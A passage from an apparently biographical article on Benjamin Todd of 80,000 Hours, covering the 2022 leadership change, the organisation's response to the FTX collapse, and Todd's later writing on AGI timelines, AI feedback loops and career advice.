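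The choice between them depends partly on how well anyone can predict which jobs will matter in ten years. A plan aimed at one role loses much of its value if the role disappears or the person turns out to be bad at it, whereas an aptitude for research or management can be applied to another problem. But someone who follows an aptitude without considering problems may become excellent at something that helps very little. Karnofsky's proposal gives more weight to personal fit, which 80,000 Hours had already admitted neglecting in its early years.

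### Handing over

In May 2022, Todd and Lempel announced in *Leadership change at 80,000 Hours* that Lempel would become chief executive and Todd president. Todd wrote that after ten years he had become "less excited about overseeing several aspects of the organisation's on-going operation". He and his colleagues had asked the board to investigate, and it recommended Lempel as the best person to lead the next stage of growth. The announcement does not describe how the board reached this view or whom else it considered. Lempel was already doing part of the job as chief of staff and expected no major change of direction. As president, Todd would have no set responsibilities, but would advise on strategy and the website, write, and help with outreach.

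He gave fuller reasons in the interview a month later. For most of the organisation's history he had both run it and written much of its central advice. He most enjoyed writing and spreading ideas, but by 2022 the organisation had almost 30 staff and four programmes, each with a leader who developed it almost as a separate product. Todd thought this made 80,000 Hours harder to run than a typical organisation of its size, and that it needed someone who wanted mainly to manage. His motivation had been falling since about 2017. He was frustrated by the flat web traffic, felt that California had used up some of his willingness to make sacrifices, and was tired of repetition ("now it's like the 10th annual review").

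Todd gave this account to a friend and colleague on the organisation's own podcast, but it fits the announcement and the figures. It also connects his departure with his main regret about strategy, since each new programme left him less time for the work he liked. He thought he had managed the growth competently, and credited routines such as weekly meetings with managers, written goals and regular feedback. He guessed that the organisation had kept over 90% of its staff.

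Lempel led 80,000 Hours for about six months. In mid-November 2022 he took leave to become interim chief executive of the British half of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities formerly known as CEA. 80,000 Hours and several related projects were legally part of these charities, which faced legal and financial problems after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. Mayer became interim head of 80,000 Hours in December. A year later Lempel was leaving for Open Philanthropy.

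In January 2024, Wiblin announced the choice of a permanent CEO in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*. A committee of five, including Wiblin and MacAskill, had considered three internal candidates and dozens of others, using work tests, staff surveys and candidates' assessments of their own successes and mistakes. It also consulted Todd and Lempel. Bowerman, who had helped with the 2011 launch, planned to take 80,000 Hours out of Effective Ventures and give it its own board.

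### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the most striking example of earning to give. 80,000 Hours had encouraged him to earn to give and presented him as a model on its website. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that in June 2022 he signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast released in April 2022 (80,000 Hours, 2022). The introduction described a choice between donating $1 billion for certain and taking a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. The gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, so a donor who cares only about the average should take it. A donor might reasonably take more risk than someone investing for themselves, because a second million pounds adds much less to one person's life than the first, while a large cause can keep using extra money.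 But large causes also have diminishing returns, and the calculation leaves out anyone who suffers if the gamble fails. Wiblin later published clarifications of how the episode had dealt with risk.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried the following month. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) condemned any illegal or immoral conduct and announced that it would remove passages that presented him as an example. By the end of November 2022, 80,000 Hours had also removed links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, which it had recommended as an employer and a source of grants.

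Todd, Cody Fenwick and Arden Koehler then revised the advice. In its list of changes, 80,000 Hours (2023) said that it now cited Bankman-Fried as a negative example of earning to give, and that it was more sceptical of trying to make a fortune in order to donate it. The three also added warnings about harmful jobs, accidental harm and acts that seem clearly wrong by ordinary standards, and they toned down talk of doing "the most good". MacAskill's 2011 argument for banking had lacked much of this discussion.

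Todd set out his conclusions in *My updates on effective altruism after FTX*, which he wrote mostly in January 2023 and lists on his website among the work he is prouder of. He had previously acted as if people in effective altruism were more trustworthy than average. He now thought this was probably true of the typical member but not of a significant minority, who were hard to identify. He argued that even if only a little over 1% were dangerous, a community that relied on trust would be vulnerable. He therefore wanted stronger boards, more attention to small signs of bad character, and extra scrutiny of allies who seemed unusually successful. He also admitted that he had tied 80,000 Hours too closely to Bankman-Fried.

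Todd still believed in the movement's core ideas, including its concern with existential risk. He argued that failing to spot a fraud has little bearing on whether a pandemic researcher is right about pandemics. He also doubted that more planning would have helped, since about 40 forecasters on a prediction site had put the chance of FTX defaulting on customers' funds that year at 1%. He thought critics paid too much attention to ideas and too little to personality, weak governance and ordinary human failings. He worried most about people he called aggressive optimisers, who are confident enough in a narrow view to break important norms for it.

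Many critics blamed effective altruism's ideas. Fortune quoted one who thought the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times, who described the movement and FTX as having "a sort of symbiotic relationship". Todd's distinction between ideas and personality is hard to maintain completely. He accepted that extreme views can attract reckless people and help them justify themselves, and the revised advice largely changed how 80,000 Hours presented its ideas.

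Some readers objected to Todd's suggestion that the community should be less welcoming to "gung-ho utilitarians", people eager to act on the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. They argued that religious and political believers also break rules for their cause, and that Bankman-Fried's ambition and callousness mattered more. Todd agreed about personality, but answered that under utilitarianism, people should maximise one thing and ordinary moral rules are open to exceptions, which removes a safeguard.

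A more damaging criticism concerned what 80,000 Hours had known. One reader complained that the podcast had promoted a false picture of Bankman-Fried's frugality. Wiblin replied that he had believed press reports and that nobody had corrected him. Others asked whether the organisation's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda Research, his trading firm, which some early staff had left in 2018. Todd answered that the team was still discussing this and hoped to say more later, and that he wished he had done more to find out what had happened there. His answer left open whether the leaders had ignored warnings or never received any, which matters for his argument about character.

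The collapse also left Todd more inclined to write about particular causes, such as AI alignment, than about the effective altruism movement itself. He had come to think effective altruism worked better as a set of ideas within an otherwise normal life than as an identity.

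## Writing on AGI and careers

Todd has been president of 80,000 Hours since he handed over the top job in 2022, and now has the time he wanted for writing. His main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He publishes a newsletter on Substack, and 80,000 Hours also puts many of the articles on its website. He also advises projects that aim to reduce risks from AI, including Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field, and an AI-focused hedge fund that he does not name.

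His writing is therefore only partly independent. 80,000 Hours uses it to recruit people into work on AI risks, and Todd takes much of his data from Epoch AI, so his agreement with Epoch is weaker evidence than it looks. Advising the hedge fund gives him a reason to be accurate, since the fund loses money on bad forecasts. But it could also give him a reason to be optimistic. If the fund holds AI or chip shares, it gains when other investors become more optimistic, and Todd's articles describe enormous possible growth in both industries. He does not give the fund's holdings or his terms with it on his website, so his claims about AI revenue and chip demand are worth checking elsewhere.

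Todd turned to AI later than some of his readers. He told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that the organisation had urged people to work on AI around 2015 or 2016, when OpenAI had just started and a DeepMind program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. He kept building the effective altruism movement himself, because the work suited his skills and the movement's members could switch causes later. He now "almost" wishes he had followed the organisation's advice.

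80,000 Hours increased its focus on AGI in 2025. In a June newsletter, 80,000 Hours (2025) repeated its argument that AGI could arrive by 2030, but added that there was a good chance it would not. By September 2026, its site had a separate section on AI careers, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*. The site's list of core problems began with loss of control of AI and extreme concentration of power, and ended with factory farming, global health and climate change.

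### The case for AGI by 2030

Todd (2025) set out his main argument in *The case for AGI by 2030*, published that April. 80,000 Hours had published the website version, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a month earlier, and Todd revised it in October 2026. He argued that four things were driving AI progress and would all continue to do so until at least 2028.

One is pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text. Each year, companies had been using about four times as much computing power for training, and algorithms had become about three times as efficient. Together, these increased "effective" computing power twelvefold a year, or about 250,000-fold over five years. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Todd estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 300,000 times as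 much effective computing power as GPT-2, and he expected another increase of that size by around 2028.

The next two drivers concern reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Companies can also let a model think for longer about each question.

The last driver is the development of agents, which are models that use memory and tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. Small gains in their reliability matter a great deal. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it will succeed 82% of the time.

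Todd projects these trends forward using measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long human experts take to do the software tasks that models can complete. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and that length was doubling every four months. If the trend held, models would be able to do tasks that take a working month, or about 160 hours, after just under six more doublings, in 2028.

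Todd expects the drivers to weaken soon afterwards. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced production to them. When AI chips can no longer take capacity from phone chips, growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only ASML can make. Todd thinks chip production might then grow by only 20% a year. If each chip also became 30% more efficient every year, computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with a tripling now. The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and the field can't keep growing at that rate. Todd concludes that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI will take over enough of the research to sustain progress or progress will slow.

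This is a good reason to expect the fastest progress before 2030, but it doesn't show that AGI is close enough to reach by then. Toby Ord, whose talk had won Todd over at Oxford, made a similar point in July 2026. He said that AI keeps going from failure to mastery on one test after another, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a hundred.

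Todd accepts that AI may stay poor at long, ill-defined work, because nobody can check the results quickly enough to train on them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin described a café in Stockholm where an AI called Mona managed two human baristas. Mona arranged the electricity and broadband, but also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin still considered it a partial success that the café operated and served coffee at all. He thought no existing test could show whether AI was improving faster at messy tasks or at clean ones. Todd is more confident, because METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection, though those are still mostly technical.

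### Experts and definitions

In April 2025 Todd also reviewed AGI forecasts from five groups of experts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the date by which each group saw a 25% chance of it.

| Group | 25% chance by | Todd's main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders (January 2025) | 2026 | They have reasons to hype their work and have been too optimistic |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | about 2032 | They lack forecasting expertise, and events have already disproved some answers |
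| Metaculus, a forecasting site (January 2025) | 2027 | Its users seem unusually interested in AI |
| Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political events (2022) | 2047 | They know less about AI and answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters (2023) | about 2029 | Its members are more inclined to think AI matters |

Every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. Todd concluded that expert opinion could neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030. He compared the situation to a plane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not, which nobody should board. The comparison supports taking precautions, but staying off a plane is a much smaller sacrifice than changing career.

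An EA Forum commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* distrusted the company leaders in particular, pointing out that Elon Musk had said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

The groups were also forecasting different things. Metaculus required some robotic skills but no ability to work on long projects, while the researchers were asked about machines that could do every task better or more cheaply than people. In early 2026, when some programmers were saying that AGI had already arrived, Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, compared four definitions:

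- Google DeepMind's researchers require the performance of a median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks.
- Yoshua Bengio and colleagues require human-level scores on ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall.
- Geoffrey Hinton requires AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- OpenAI requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

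Todd answered no on all four. The best models could do several hours of programming, but they could not organise a contractor to decorate a bathroom, run a vending machine while someone tried to scam them, or beat children at Pokémon. By October, the Pokémon example was out of date. Todd reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours, around human level, using only the images on the screen.

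Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would drop the term "AGI". She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge from inside. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so she would rather name a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Todd largely agrees and lists similar milestones, but he keeps "AGI" in his headlines because people search for it. This leads to a problem in his main article, which defines AGI as beating people at almost all cognitive tasks, while its later revenue forecast concerns AI that can do most remote work, which is easier to achieve.

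### Three feedback loops

In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (February 2026), Todd asked what would follow if AI became a true "digital worker". He described three loops that could each speed up change.

The algorithmic loop starts when AI can do AI research. Suppose that doubling the research effort, with the same chips, makes algorithms three times as efficient. The company can then run three times as many AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If doubling the effort improves the algorithms by only 50%, each round adds less than the one before and the loop fades. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research institute, estimated that the loop would most likely produce three years of progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten years' worth. At recent rates, three years of progress would turn 10 million digital researchers into 270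 million.

Todd thinks this loop is more likely than not. In May he argued that the AI research workforce had been growing by 30% or 40% a year while algorithms became three times as efficient, which suggests very high returns. However, researchers use chips to run experiments, and the number of chips was also growing quickly. Some of the gain must be due to the extra chips, so these figures do not meet his own condition that the chips stay the same. A shortage of chips for experiments could also stop the loop. Wiblin thought Anthropic might replace all of its staff with AI and find research went only twice as fast, though he could also imagine it going 10 or 20 times as fast. Ord added that coding may not be the main limit on research, since somebody still has to choose the experiments and invent new designs.

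In the chip loop, revenue from AI pays for more chips, which run more and better AI, which earns more revenue. For example, if a chip costs $2 an hour to run but does work worth $20, its owner can use the profit to buy more chips. Todd considers the evidence for this loop stronger, because AI companies' revenue has been growing faster than their computing power. The loop stops if extra AI workers no longer earn enough to cover their cost, or if manufacturers cannot make chips fast enough. In his own AGI article, Todd predicts such a shortage from about 2029, though he thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might overcome it.

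In the robot loop, robots build factories, solar panels and more robots. Today a company can double its machines but cannot manufacture workers, so output grows slowly. If it could build both, doubling them would about double its output. Epoch AI calculated that general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 would raise economic growth to 30% a year. The loop would not start if there were too many tasks that robots could not do or that governments did not let them do. Its speed would depend on how quickly robots could build a complete production line, and energy would eventually limit its size.

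Most economists do not expect growth like this, and Todd acknowledges that financial markets don't either. He replies that economists usually model AI as a tool that helps workers, and that robots that replace workers would lead to explosive growth in almost any standard model. He is probably right about the models, but the disagreement is then about whether such robots are coming, and in the article he assumes that AI will keep improving.

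### Advice on careers and skills

Todd began turning these forecasts into advice in 2025, publishing *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* in April and *How not to lose your job to AI* in June. In May 2026 Penguin published his rewritten book, *80,000 Hours*, which he calls "my life's work". He promoted it in long podcast interviews and hoped it would become a standard careers book. Some people joked that he should have called it "8,000 Hours", because the next few years could matter so much. He says most of the book is a general method for choosing a career, whatever causes the reader cares about, and that his views on AI take up a fairly small part.

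He plans around three timelines. In the fast one, AI automates AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the medium one, shortages delay this until the early 2030s. In the slow one, progress levels off, potentially for decades. In October 2026 he put the chances very roughly at 40% for fast, 30% for medium and 30% for everything else, and said his estimates could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

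Other people's estimates often appear beside Todd's. In February 2026, forecasters he met in California told him there was a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Qureshi, who interviewed Todd in May, credited both figures to "leading AI researchers" in the episode summary. Todd's own estimate in early 2026 was about 25% by the end of 2028.

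Todd thinks the timeline a person should plan for depends on how much more useful they could become by waiting. A senior official already has influence and will not gain much more, so it makes sense to act now, while few people are working on the problem and the world is least prepared. A new graduate has little influence, but Todd suggests that after ten years in government they might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much. Even with a 50% chance that AGI came first, waiting for a tenfold gain would be worth five times as much on average as acting now. On The Cognitive Revolution, he suggested asking when your own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive.

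Ord reached nearly the same advice from longer timelines. He thought a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could arrive first, which is a small loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good. He also wanted different people to prepare for different dates, so that they did not all make the same bet. The advice therefore depends less on Todd's forecasts than on the tenfold figure. That figure is a guess, and most graduates who join a government never become influential.

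Todd recommends that people who want to move quickly take a short course, talk to people in the field, apply for many jobs and produce a piece of work to show employers. He says that some people have switched within months, but that many of the jobs are very competitive. He stresses that organisations also need managers, communicators and policy staff. People who stay in their jobs can donate, correct misconceptions or build political support for a pause in AI development. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, November 2026) also argues for public pressure on governments.

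Todd is more reassuring about unemployment. His favourite example is radiologists, whose jobs people have long expected AI to take. Their employment has risen, and he puts their average pay in the United States at around $500,000. He says this is because they spend only about a third of their time on images.

A radiologist might spend two hours of a six-hour day on images and four on everything else. If AI makes the image work twice as fast, the same work takes five hours, and output per hour rises by 20%. If the image work takes no time, the rest still takes four hours, and output per hour rises by 50%. A hospital that wanted the same amount of work would need a sixth fewer radiologists in the first case and a third fewer in the second. The number of jobs grows only if cheaper scans lead hospitals to order enough extra ones.

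Employment of bank tellers went through both stages. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers each branch needed, but they made branches so much cheaper that banks opened more of them, and teller employment rose for another 20 years. It then fell as customers moved to online banking.

This is less comforting given how fast Todd thinks AI may advance. In another of his examples, AI does 0.5% of a job one year, 4% the next and 32% the year after, then almost everything. At that rate, the good years would end long before 20 had passed. He thinks 10% unemployment is quite likely, partly because of the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) also expects jobs to change radically, but argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

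Todd advises learning skills that AI cannot fully take over, that make AI more useful, that produce things people want much more of, and that others cannot learn quickly. AI cannot fully take over waiting tables at an expensive restaurant, but other people can learn to do it quickly. Electricians who work on data centres fit his criteria better, and their pay has already risen. He still would not advise a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap is large. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) summarises his advice as moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear.

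Todd sees little point in looking for a job that will still be safe in 40 years. By then, he argues, either AI will have caused a catastrophe or society will be 100 or 1,000 times richer. These two outcomes leave out his own slow timeline, in which AI automates a lot of work but the economy otherwise carries on much as before.

### The forecasts against events

In October 2026, Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what he and others had predicted, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd had been right that all four drivers of AI progress would keep working, but his numerical forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he had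 predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had mastered even the test's hardest tier.

Todd's argument predicted that AI would improve fastest in mathematics, because computers can check the answers. Results in mathematics are much weaker evidence of whether AI can manage a café.

Pretraining has also kept working, though companies have scaled it up somewhat more slowly than before. In his updated article for 80,000 Hours, Todd explains that newer drivers offered larger gains. His main evidence that pretraining still works is Mythos, an Anthropic model that scored well above the trend on a set of benchmarks, probably because of a much larger pretraining run. Wiblin estimated that the model brought AI capabilities forward by about three months.

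Companies have less room to scale up reinforcement learning than they did when Todd first wrote. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it much faster than total training compute. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. Further progress therefore depends more on the supply of chips, which Todd expects to tighten towards 2030.

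His revenue forecast depends heavily on which trend he extends. In May he cited Anthropic's first-quarter growth, which would have multiplied its revenue by 80 if it had continued for a year. In October he used the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue is now about $100 billion a year. It would reach $10 trillion in four years if it grew a little over threefold a year, or in about two and a half years at the latest rate. Todd expects growth to slow if AI stops improving.

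Todd's timeline seems to have shortened during the year. In February he thought it quite likely that progress would slow after 2028 and that the algorithmic loop would start only in the 2030s. By October he considered the fast timeline more likely than the medium one. Wiblin said in July that his own forecast had moved about a year earlier since January, and that this was fairly typical of people who follow the subject closely.
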